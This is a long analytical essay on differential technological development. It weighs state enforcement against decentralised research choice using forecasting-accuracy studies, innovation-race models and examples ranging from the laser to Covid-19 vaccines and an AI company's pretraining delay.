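# Is state control of technological development more dangerous than decentralised choice when the effects of research are hard to predict?

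## What is the disagreement about?

Differential technological development is the strategy of slowing harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. A government following it might fund vaccine research generously and ban experiments that make viruses more contagious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and people now use it mostly when discussing biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

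The disagreement is mainly about who should decide which technologies are developed. A state can impose its choices on every laboratory, including those whose researchers think the state is mistaken. Under decentralised choice, researchers, funders and firms each decide what to work on, and no authority can stop any of them. Both arrangements will produce mistakes because the effects of research are hard to foresee, and the question is which arrangement's mistakes are more dangerous.

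### Two wordings of the principle

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, particularly those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) restated the principle as slowing "the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. The beneficial technologies in this version also include those that protect against natural dangers.

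Preventing the implementation of a technology is different from preventing its development. To stop people using a technology, a state can watch factories, sales and armies. To stop its development, the state has to watch laboratories, often before anyone has seen the harm. The word "development" shouldn't be given too much weight, since the 2002 paper already mentions delaying the development of biological weapons. But the wider wording causes the difficulty, because it requires somebody to judge research by effects that have not happened yet.

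It is also unclear which technologies belong on which side. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looks purely protective, although many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human one, among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because it would help against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. Existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, are often easy to sort, but the principle is meant for new ones, which are harder.

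### If everything gets invented anyway

Scientists facing funding cuts often reply that the cuts are futile because someone will build whatever is feasible. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a precise version of this claim. As stated in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), it holds that unless research and development effectively cease, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

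The conjecture concerns capabilities, so it does not require anyone to build every conceivable machine. A neglected capability may arrive by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route easy enough to need only a tiny effort. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg mentions the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage envisioned in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have done so. The conjecture could still be false if some capability is physically possible but too difficult however long people try, or if people never develop one that they could have.

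Bostrom answers the charge of futility by arguing that timing and order matter even if the conjecture is true. There is no dangerous interval if a defence arrives before the weapon it counters, and when that isn't possible, a shorter interval makes it more likely that luck and stopgap measures will be enough. Society may also be better able to cope with a weapon that arrives later. Bostrom adds in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in the online introduction *Differential technological development*, that it matters who develops a technology and in what setting, and that funders can influence both. Sandberg argues that humanity could have invented vaccines before it began long sea voyages, which would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

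Bostrom concedes that changing the order in which technologies are developed would not solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage over defence once technology has matured.

If the conjecture is true, a state's misguided ban delays a remedy rather than preventing it, so the harm depends on what happens during the delay. But the conjecture assumes that research continues, and a sufficiently powerful state could stop it everywhere. Bostrom regards such a complete halt as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

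### How far a state can go

"State control" can mean anything from withholding a grant to global policing, and objections to one may not apply to the other.

Funding is the mildest instrument of state control. In 1996 the United States Congress passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private money kept the research going, as Sandberg recounts, and individual states funded it to stop it moving overseas. When a state only refuses to fund research, people who disagree can still look for money elsewhere. Every stronger measure binds them, and the term "state-enforced development" makes sense only for those measures.

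A state can also regulate how a technology is used. A 1995 international protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people, but it does not stop anyone from studying lasers, and weapons that dazzle people or blind instruments have appeared since. Incomplete control is sometimes enough. Bostrom gives ozone-destroying chemicals as a case where imperfect enforcement may be sufficient.

Banning research intervenes at an earlier stage. Most countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, and Sandberg attributes the apparent success of those bans to very low demand. Sandberg also finds that research is more sensitive to prohibition than technologies are, because scientists usually work in the open, inside institutions that try to obey the law. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use bans sparingly, because bans have the most effect at the stage when the state knows least about what it is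 banning.

In an even stronger measure, the state forbids the work to everyone else and carries on with it alone. Bostrom imagines a world of "easy nukes", in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, and considers a ban on all nuclear physics outside high-security government facilities. University departments would close, and outside scientists could no longer repeat the official work or look for what government scientists had missed.

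Even that would leave other countries free to proceed, so the strongest form is worldwide enforcement. Bostrom discusses a case in which a device able to destroy the biosphere is about to spread, and argues that responsible states should first press the others to accept controls and, if persuasion fails, use force. The 2019 paper goes into more detail, describing a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour and officers intervene. The scheme would cost about $140 per person a year, less than one per cent of world output. Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive the worst inventions would need policing and global governance of roughly this strength, but he says almost nothing about the drawbacks and does not reach an overall verdict.

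### The argument against enforcement

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied to that paper. The relevant argument takes up only a few sentences of Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), and it is easier to examine with its premises set apart:

1. Nobody can reliably predict the effects of research.
2. A state applies one prediction to everyone under its authority.
3. When the prediction is wrong, the mistake is therefore large.
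4. The mistake is likely to persist, because the state locks its choices in for long periods.
5. While it persists, nobody else is doing the protective research, the work on a remedy or defence, that would correct it.

The conclusion is that a state which enforces differential technological development is dangerous even when it means well.

Evidence is needed on how unreliable predictions are, but unreliability alone cannot settle the comparison, because individuals' predictions are unreliable too. The state differs in that it binds everyone to one guess and leaves no one free to repair the damage if that guess is wrong. The claim that no one is left is the easiest to overstate, since a ban on making a virus more contagious need not stop anyone from working on a vaccine. Tabarrok replies that real rules are imprecise. For instance, research into cheaper vaccine manufacture may also make pathogens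 easier to produce, so a rule aimed at the danger can block the remedy as well. This reply seems right for broad bans but much less so for narrow ones.

Tabarrok objects to some kinds of state action more than others. Tabarrok accepts that a government could do good by speeding up beneficial technologies, even if it chose them at random, and that moderate international policing of risky technologies might bring some easy gains.

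The fifth premise rests on the assumption that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Tabarrok adds that some white balls are antidotes to black ones, and reasons that it is safer for many people to draw at once than for one person to draw alone, because the antidote may then be drawn at the same time as the danger.

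Suppose the urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and one antidote, and disaster follows if the black ball comes out before the antidote. The chance of safety is 50 per cent when balls are drawn one at a time and about 56 per cent when they are drawn two at a time. With a thousand balls, drawing in pairs adds only a twentieth of a percentage point. The number of antidotes matters far more. With three antidotes and single draws, the chance of safety is 75 per cent. It falls to 50 per cent if the state mistakenly blocks two of them, and to zero if it blocks all three. So the argument against enforcement depends less on how many people are inventing things than on whether several different remedies exist and the state would block most of them.

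Some dangers may have no antidote. Bostrom notes that protective technology may be impossible for nuclear weapons. A reader replying to Tabarrok's essay added that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it, since some dangerous technologies need to be released only once, in one place, while the protection has to be everywhere. Tabarrok responded by defining an antidote as something cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger if both appear together. With this definition his reasoning holds, but it is much harder to believe that every danger has an antidote.

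Tabarrok contrasts the state with individuals, who cannot avoid differential development. Nobody can contribute equally to every field, so a biologist who takes up vaccines is favouring them over whatever else that career might have advanced. If the choice turns out badly, other people's different choices hedge against it. Individuals' choices can still do harm, but they cannot respond to uncertainty by staying neutral.

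The strongest argument against decentralised choice is that, with some technologies, one careless actor can cause irreversible harm. Each additional actor free to develop them adds another chance of disaster, even if everyone else shows better judgement. Philosophers call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse, in which one well-meaning actor's misjudgement is enough to cause a harm that all the others would have avoided.

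### What "more dangerous" can mean

The two sides can talk past each other because "more dangerous" may mean that errors are more likely, larger, or slower to correct. A system can be more dangerous in one of these senses and less dangerous in another.

Suppose a hundred laboratories could each work on a remedy that the world will need. A well-advised state has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the work worthless, and its decision binds all hundred. If the laboratories choose for themselves, each has a 30 per cent chance of making the same mistake, independently of the others. The state is less likely to be wrong, and under it fewer laboratories on average fail to work on the remedy, ten rather than thirty. But state control also brings a 10 per cent chance that nobody works on the remedy, while with a hundred independent choices that chance is practically nil.

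Now suppose the state takes twenty years to reverse a mistake and a laboratory takes two. The average loss becomes 200 laboratory-years under the state and 60 under free choice, so free choice now has the lower average loss, even though neither side's judgement has changed. If the state could reverse a mistake in five years, its average loss would be 50, again lower than under free choice.

None of this arithmetic applies to irreversible harm. If someone releases a self-replicating organism that nobody can recall, the outcome is the same whether a ministry or a single laboratory released it, and however quickly either admits the error, so all that matters is how likely a release is.

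## How well can anyone predict what research will lead to?

The argument against enforcement begins with the claim that nobody can reliably predict whether researchers will achieve something, when they will, or whether it will do more good than harm. For example, a government that wants a vaccine to arrive before an engineered virus must correctly predict whether both are feasible, which would come first without its help, and whether work on the vaccine would make the virus easier to build.

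Fairly good estimates of when two technologies will arrive can still give a poor forecast of which will come first. Suppose a government expects a defence in ten years and the matching weapon in twelve, with a standard deviation of three years on each date. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the weapon arrives first about 32 per cent of the time. The order is easier to predict if the same events, such as a recession, would delay both.

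Waiting for better information has a drawback too. David Collingridge described the problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his early-1980s book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built factories, habits and other technologies around it, and changing course has become difficult. The economist Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, gives an example of how existing investment can slow change. New American industries adopted electric power early, but established ones tended to wait until their old factories wore out, and in 1910 only a quarter of the country's factories used it. Collingridge recommended preferring choices that are easy to reverse, which reduces the harm from a wrong prediction but doesn't make predictions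 more accurate.

### Whether and when

A few researchers have checked old technology forecasts against what happened. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was wrong by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's time span. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 therefore succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for further ahead did. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

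Kott and Perconti got a much more encouraging result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate each from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76.

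Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from the scoring. For the higher figure, Kott and Perconti asked only whether a working system existed anywhere in the developed world by 2020. For the lower one, Fye and colleagues also scored the timing. If someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the weapon came too early.

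The score of 0.76 overstates how well forecasters predicted even whether a technology would appear. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that appeared without anyone having forecast them, though they acknowledge that such a miss is as serious as a false alarm. They also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which advocates of differential development worry about most. However, they removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research goes well" into a plain prediction, which may have made some forecasts look worse than they were.

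Some fields are easier to forecast than others. In the military study, forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar split among 100 forecasts from 1967. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50 per cent in any other field, including biotechnology. Albright suggests that computing already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, so forecasters could extrapolate from them.

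A later study supports the idea that trends help in forecasting. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts of ten years or more, on population, energy and the economy as well as technology, and found that about a third succeeded. Forecasts that extended quantitative trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those that relied on expert opinion, although nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report. The success rate for technology alone was 37 per cent. Mullins had also worked on the 2013 paper and used the same 30 per cent rule, so the difference between 37 and 14 per cent suggests that results depend heavily on which old documents are checked.

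Muehlhauser concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is difficult to learn much from any of these exercises. He had commissioned the Mullins study for a grantmaking organisation that wanted to know how far to trust its own forecasts. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 could mean a single universal vaccine or several common ones. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and their results usually can't be compared with those of a simple method. Anyone can also get a high score by predicting only what is nearly certain. These problems seem a good reason not to treat any of the percentages as *the* accuracy of technology forecasting. The finding that dates are harder to predict than outcomes is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on the exact figures.

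Forecast dates for AI can move by more than a year within a few months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The date marks when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He made the change within three months of the group publishing its forecasting model, and a second forecaster's date moved by a similar amount. The group changed its dates only slightly in its next update.

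Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, so the revision does not in itself count against the group. But a government that had timed its safety rules by the earlier forecast would have found three months later that it had over a year less than planned.

### Choosing between projects

Governments also make predictions when they decide which research to fund. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, panels of scientists rank the proposals, and each proposal receives a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). The agency mostly funds proposals in that order until the money runs out. Researchers disagree about whether these scores predict anything, though both sides have used nearly the same data, on grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008.

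In an analysis of more than 130,000 of these grants, a panel score about ten points worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer papers among applicants with similar track records. The panels seem to have noticed something in the proposals that was not evident from those track records.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, repeated the exercise with only the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Among these grants, the score accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. If one grant with above-average citations were paired with one with below-average citations, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54 per cent of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced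 no citations at all.

These results are compatible. With so many grants, even a weak tendency shows up clearly in the averages, and the first analysis also included poorly scored grants, which are easy to tell from strong ones. Panels can separate strong proposals from weak ones but can barely rank the strong ones. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers identify the top fifth of proposals and then choose among them by lottery. Neither analysis can show what the rejected proposals would have produced, and citations measure how much attention scientists pay to a result, not whether it benefits anyone else.

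Predicting the result of a single experiment is not obviously easier. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed panels of five AI researchers 45 pairs of competing methods and asked which method in each pair would do better on standard tests. The majority was right on 22 pairs, about what random guessing would give. Individual researchers agreed with their panel's majority 75 per cent of the time, not much more than the 69 per cent expected if all five had guessed at random.

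Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier comparisons. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and 77 per cent of a larger set of 1,585. The 45 pairs were deliberately difficult, and the model's lead of seven pairs over the researchers could partly be luck. Still, the result suggests that past experiments contain information about future ones that experienced researchers fail to use.

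### What inventors thought their inventions were for

People can know that a device works and still fail to predict how it will be used. Rosenberg reports that the patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. The laser later transformed the telephone business, but only in combination with optical fibre, which was too crude in the early 1960s to carry calls. To see the laser's importance, the lawyers would also have had to foresee usable optical fibre.

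Inventors usually start from a narrow problem, and they tend to picture a new technology as a supplement to the old one. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between places that wires couldn't connect, such as two ships, and did not think of broadcasting. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer, said in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations also suited a department store's billing.

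Experts can also be wrong about what is feasible. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a gas turbine would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with little more than one pound for existing aircraft engines, and judged it impractical for aircraft. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

Rosenberg admits that this evidence is anecdotal. The cases come from the most important inventions of the last two centuries, and nobody collects inventors' correct guesses, so the cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. They do show that people can badly misjudge a technology even when it already exists and they know it well.

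Most of these errors were failures to foresee benefits. A government considering a ban has to weigh a danger that somebody has already described against uses that nobody has thought of yet, and it will tend to give those uses no weight. Unforeseen uses can include weapons, but in medicine some are remedies. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions and now use them for more than 20 different conditions, largely because they discovered new uses after the drugs were in the clinic.

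### Protective or dangerous?

Judging whether a technology will do more good than harm is even harder, because it requires predicting how other people will respond. Sandberg recounts that when Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible.

Nielsen has collected technologies that some well-informed people classify as offensive and others as defensive, often while insisting that the answer is obvious. One is the second-strike nuclear weapon, which is meant to survive an attack and hit back. It looks offensive because it can devastate a country, but also defensive because its purpose is to deter anyone from attacking first. Nielsen thinks the answer may depend on the owner's military doctrine, its institutions, its relations with its rival, and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first.

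Reagan's proposed missile shield would make war more likely if the threat of retaliation keeps the peace, but it would save lives if deterrence is likely to fail anyway. So engineers could agree on how many missiles the shield would stop and still disagree about whether to build it.

Geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale changes to the climate, is another of Nielsen's cases. Some see it as a defence against global warming, but the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it might disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of a large population. Bostrom's 2019 paper gives geoengineering as an example of something not to develop, but only in forms that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. People can agree more easily on how to classify a technology when the category is narrow. For example, someone could accept Bostrom's objection and still support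 research into forms of geoengineering that only a group of governments could use.

Superintelligence is harder to settle this way. Bostrom argued for promoting it in 2002 because it might help against nanotechnology and because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. Nielsen objects that it would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and wonders whether such judgements follow whatever people are worried about at the time, which in 2002 was more often nanotechnology. A state that had written the 2002 list into law would have been speeding up a technology that many of today's advocates of differential development want to slow. The classification might change again, since Nielsen now thinks it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection will prove essential.

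States have made this kind of mistake with technologies much closer to practical use. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, he was told that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors saw no reason to block its publication. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

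The censors missed the military application even though the state had a strong motive to find it, employed officials to look for such uses, and could question the author. One case can't show how often censors fail, because the dangerous papers they suppressed are hard to count. It does show that they can err in either direction. Critics of enforcement mostly worry that a state will block a remedy by mistake, but the same lack of foresight will also lead it to let dangerous work through, and its restrictions will then provide less safety than they appear to.

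### When anticipation works

Some effects can still be predicted. Sandberg argues that solar power is fairly obviously beneficial on the whole, and that a new poison that stays in the environment for a long time is fairly obviously harmful. Effects tend to be easier to anticipate under any of three conditions.

Some dangers are predictable because they come from the feature that defines the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be much more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Likewise, "gain-of-function" experiments designed to make a pathogen spread more easily carry an obvious risk of accident and misuse.

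People can foresee some effects when a technology improves along a smooth trend. As the cost of reading DNA fell, they could see that keeping one's genome private would become nearly impossible. If a technology spreads slowly or unevenly, people can also observe the harm while there is still time to respond, as they did with car safety.

According to Sandberg, prediction is least reliable when a technology's important effects are indirect or when it has many unrelated uses. This fits the disputed cases, such as missile shields, where the argument is about how the other side would respond to a system whose purpose is clear. It also means that one technology can be predictable in some respects and not in others. Sandberg considers it very foreseeable that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, will enable new kinds of scams, since this only requires them to get better at something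 they already do. But AI has so many uses that its overall balance of good and harm is among the hardest things to foresee.

The first premise of the argument against enforcement is therefore too strong. It seems right about most new and general-purpose technologies, but wrong about a small class of research whose purpose is itself dangerous. This class includes some of the experiments that governments would most like to restrict.

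### Does a state predict better than everyone else?

There is little direct evidence, and it does not show that governments predict better than others. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents succeeded about as often as forecasts from elsewhere, although the government forecasts were more open to interpretation. Adding up Mullins's results for each document shows that reports by governments and international bodies were right about 36 per cent of the time and the rest about 32 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

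These forecasts were published, however, and a state's main advantage is its unpublished information. It may know what rival countries are building, and it can require companies to disclose accidents and failed experiments. The American committee of 1940 would presumably have judged gas turbines differently if it had known how far the British had got with them. If models trained on past results become good at predicting new ones, as Wen and colleagues hope, a state that could compel every laboratory to hand over its unpublished results might predict better than any of them. This is speculative, and a large company might develop that ability first.

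Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. Since 1952 an American law has allowed the government to keep patents secret if publishing them would harm national security. Sandberg reports that this secrecy reduced later invention based on the patents, even after officials lifted it. An official who misjudges a secret invention will hear from few of the people who might have seen another use for it. Researchers who depend on that official for money or permission also have a reason not to voice their doubts, though none of the accuracy studies measured how often this happens.

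Political incentives can also distort a state's forecasts. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it, and Sandberg notes that established industries often use public-interest arguments against their competitors. A government under this kind of pressure may declare a technology harmful without having honestly tried to predict its effects. Private actors can be biased too, as Maxim was when he had a gun to sell, but the dairy farmers had to persuade only one government to get margarine banned across the country.

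Society can get some of the benefits of pooling information without giving anyone the power to forbid research. Nielsen recommends regularly re-evaluating which technologies count as protective, using independent judgements from diverse sources, and suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help. A government could consult such a market like anyone else, but it could not easily share its secret information there, and that information is the best reason to think it might predict the effects of research better than others.

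## Can individuals avoid favouring some technologies over others?

Tabarrok argues that individuals can't stay neutral because time and money are limited. An hour or a dollar spent on one project can't be spent on another, so researchers, funders and firms favour some technologies over others, whether or not they think about the consequences.

### Effects and intentions

People cannot avoid favouring some technologies over others, though they can do so unintentionally. A chemist who chooses a subject for money, prestige or interest, without asking whether it makes the world safer, still advances one technology rather than another. Ignoring the consequences therefore does not make the choice neutral, and it leaves the choice to motives that are not reliable guides to safety.

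Some projects may be exceptions because they are close to neutral. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a development which helps attack and defence equally is generally neutral for security. Someone could also try to speed up everything at once, for instance by writing better software for scientists. Paul Christiano, whom *Differential technological development* quotes, argues that general progress matters much less in the long run than its direction. If the world of 1900 had arrived in 1800, people would have had a more pleasant century, but the same things would have happened afterwards, a hundred years sooner. To find a neutral project, though, a researcher has to predict how it will affect attack and defence, and staying neutral was meant to avoid such predictions.

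A more serious gap in the argument is that people can favour a technology with their own effort without changing how fast it develops. If a biologist turns down a job and an equally good candidate takes it, the research goes ahead as before. Tabarrok's argument establishes that everyone must choose where to work or invest, but how much that choice matters depends on what others would have done otherwise.

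### When a guess is worth following

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two projects. One will prevent a certain amount of harm and the other will cause the same amount, but the researcher can only guess which is which. If such guesses are right half the time, acting on them does not reduce harm on average. The researcher may as well take the project that better suits their talents, since giving that up would have no expected benefit.

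Suppose the guesses are right 54 per cent of the time, which is about how often the grant with the better review score was the more cited of two in the study of American medical research. Choosing the project that looks safer over the one that looks more dangerous is then worth 16 per cent of the harm at stake, because each project's expected value is 8 per cent of that harm, positive for the safer-looking project and negative for the other. So it makes sense to switch projects if the harm at stake is more than about six times what the researcher would give up. If the guesses are right 60 per cent of the time, the harm only has to be more than two and a half times what the researcher would give up.

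Even a slight ability to predict the effects of research is therefore worth using when the potential harm is large. But only the harm that depends on the individual researcher counts here, and for most people in most fields that is small.

Guesses can also be worse than chance. A company that will profit from a technology has a motive to believe it is protective, and if this makes its guesses right only 46 per cent of the time, following them does harm on average. Such a company would do better to ignore its own opinion about safety, but it is unlikely to know that its guesses are worse than chance.

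### What competition favours

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) examines which research gets done when everyone pursues the best reward. It begins with two researchers and two unsolved problems, one more valuable than the other. Putting a second researcher on the same problem makes a solution more likely, but doesn't double the chance.

Suppose two researchers can choose between a problem worth 10 and another worth 4. One researcher working alone has a 50 per cent chance of solving either, and two working on the same problem have a 60 per cent chance. The expected value of their work is 6 if both take the valuable problem and 7 if they take one each. Yet both will take the valuable problem, because each expects 3 from an equal split of the reward, and working alone on the other problem is worth only 2. The second researcher to join adds 1 to the total but earns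 3, and the other 2 come out of the first researcher's expected reward.

When there are many researchers, they crowd into the attractive problems until each can expect to gain no more from these than from the least attractive problem anyone works on. Competition also makes them hurry to solve valuable problems that could wait, because a competitor might solve them first. In a simple version of Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, in which researchers never move to a new problem, the best allocation is worth up to about 20 per cent more than the competitive one. They think the losses can be much larger when researchers do move, because each solution forces everyone else working on that problem to start again on another.

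The bias in this model comes from competition alone. Inventors capture the full value of what they invent, so the bias can't come from ignoring benefits or harms to other people. Patents do not remove the bias, because they give people rights over solutions but not over unsolved problems.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find a somewhat different bias. In their model, firms race for easy but less valuable inventions, and they take on difficult ones when they can keep a larger share of the benefit. The second tendency is probably bad for protective research, because a company that prevents an epidemic will find it hard to charge the people it protected.

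The two models sometimes differ on what competition neglects. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, very valuable problems can be overcrowded as well as easy ones, so too many people might be working on an important remedy, whereas in Bryan and Lemus's model too few might be working on it if something easier is available. This is partly because Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers can switch projects freely and never duplicate each other's work, so there is no harm in everyone working on the best project.

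The Covid-19 pandemic provides some evidence. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine worth 10 and a drug worth 6, where whichever arrives second loses half its value because the first has already dealt with part of the disease. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total of 13, while inventing the drug first gives 11. A firm with no competitors would take both inventions into account. If there are a hundred equally able firms, each has only a 1 per cent chance of winning the second race, so it cares mostly about winning the first and pursues the drug, which is quicker to develop. Raising the rewards for all research in the field makes this worse, because it attracts more firms.

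Vaccines made up 46 per cent of Covid-19 drug projects begun before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and 19 per cent of those begun afterwards. Later entrants had less experience with vaccines, but this doesn't fully explain the fall, because the share also fell from 76 to 51 per cent among firms that had already worked on both a vaccine and a drug for infectious disease. The racing theory predicts this, although the experienced firms most interested in vaccines may simply have started first.

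Bryan and colleagues estimate that, in the best allocation, 74 per cent more firms would have worked on vaccines in the first half of 2020. Most of that shortfall disappears if firms can capture the full social value of their inventions, so racing seems to have been the smaller problem. The estimate depends on assumptions about how difficult firms expected the projects to be, which Bryan and colleagues took from past approval times.

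None of these models includes harm to bystanders. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) does, and assumes that unregulated scientists and firms ignore this harm completely. That assumption is too strong, because some of them do care about the harm, but competition seldom rewards them for it.

The default is therefore biased, but that doesn't mean anyone can correct it. Bryan and Lemus show that to steer research in the right direction, a policy must account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Such knowledge is scarce, given how badly experts have judged even inventions that already existed. Bryan and colleagues are more optimistic, because people often know roughly which inventions would be valuable. That was true of vaccines in 2020, but is much less true of technologies that nobody has needed yet.

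### Governments choose too

A government that funds research also has to choose, because it can't pay for every proposal. Its purchases favour some technologies even when it doesn't intend them to and doesn't ban the alternatives. Nuclear submarines used light-water reactors, and Gans recounts that private companies then invested in the same design for civilian power, although heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first and were probably safer.

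A government also cannot become neutral by subsidising everything in a field equally. In Bryan and colleagues' model, a general subsidy attracts more firms, and the added competition pushes them further towards quick, less valuable projects. They recommend subsidising only the difficult and valuable projects, or promising to pay for a vaccine at the value it had before any drug existed. From late May 2020, governments introduced large subsidies for vaccines, but companies that preferred to work on drugs could still do so.

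If individuals may favour some technologies because they can't avoid doing so, a government may do the same with its grants and purchases, since any money it spends on research has to go to something. This doesn't justify bans, because a government doesn't have to stop other people from spending their own money on research.

A defender of bans could reply that permitting research is also a choice. A government that could stop a dangerous experiment but doesn't affects which technologies get developed, just as a biologist does by working on something else. This seems correct, and it means that neither individuals nor the state can avoid favouring some technologies over others. The difference between them has to be that a state's ban binds people who disagree.

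Paying for some research differs less from forbidding the rest when the payments are very large. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume a fixed number of researchers, so every scientist whom a subsidy attracts has to leave some other project. A state that hired nearly all the country's virologists would leave few to work on the remedies it had overlooked, even if it had forbidden nothing. Still, a university or a charity could hire some of them back, which a ban would prevent.

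### How much can one actor change?

Individuals can usually do more by joining a neglected field than by leaving a crowded one. In the example with two researchers, if one moves from the crowded problem to the neglected one, the chance of solving the crowded problem falls only from 60 to 50 per cent, while the chance of solving the neglected one rises from zero to 50 per cent. If the crowded field is dangerous and the neglected one protective, most of the benefit of the move comes from the extra protective work rather than from the reduction in dangerous work.

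One might expect large companies to have more influence over the fields they leave. An unusually clear test came in November 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

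According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects on alignment and related work. Through these two measures, a private company deliberately pursued differential technological development.

The six-week delay itself probably has little effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of its length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The figure is small partly because Anthropic is continuing the rest of its research in the meantime.

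Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over more of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The forecasts are very uncertain, but a rule that applies to every such model could plausibly matter more than a single postponement.

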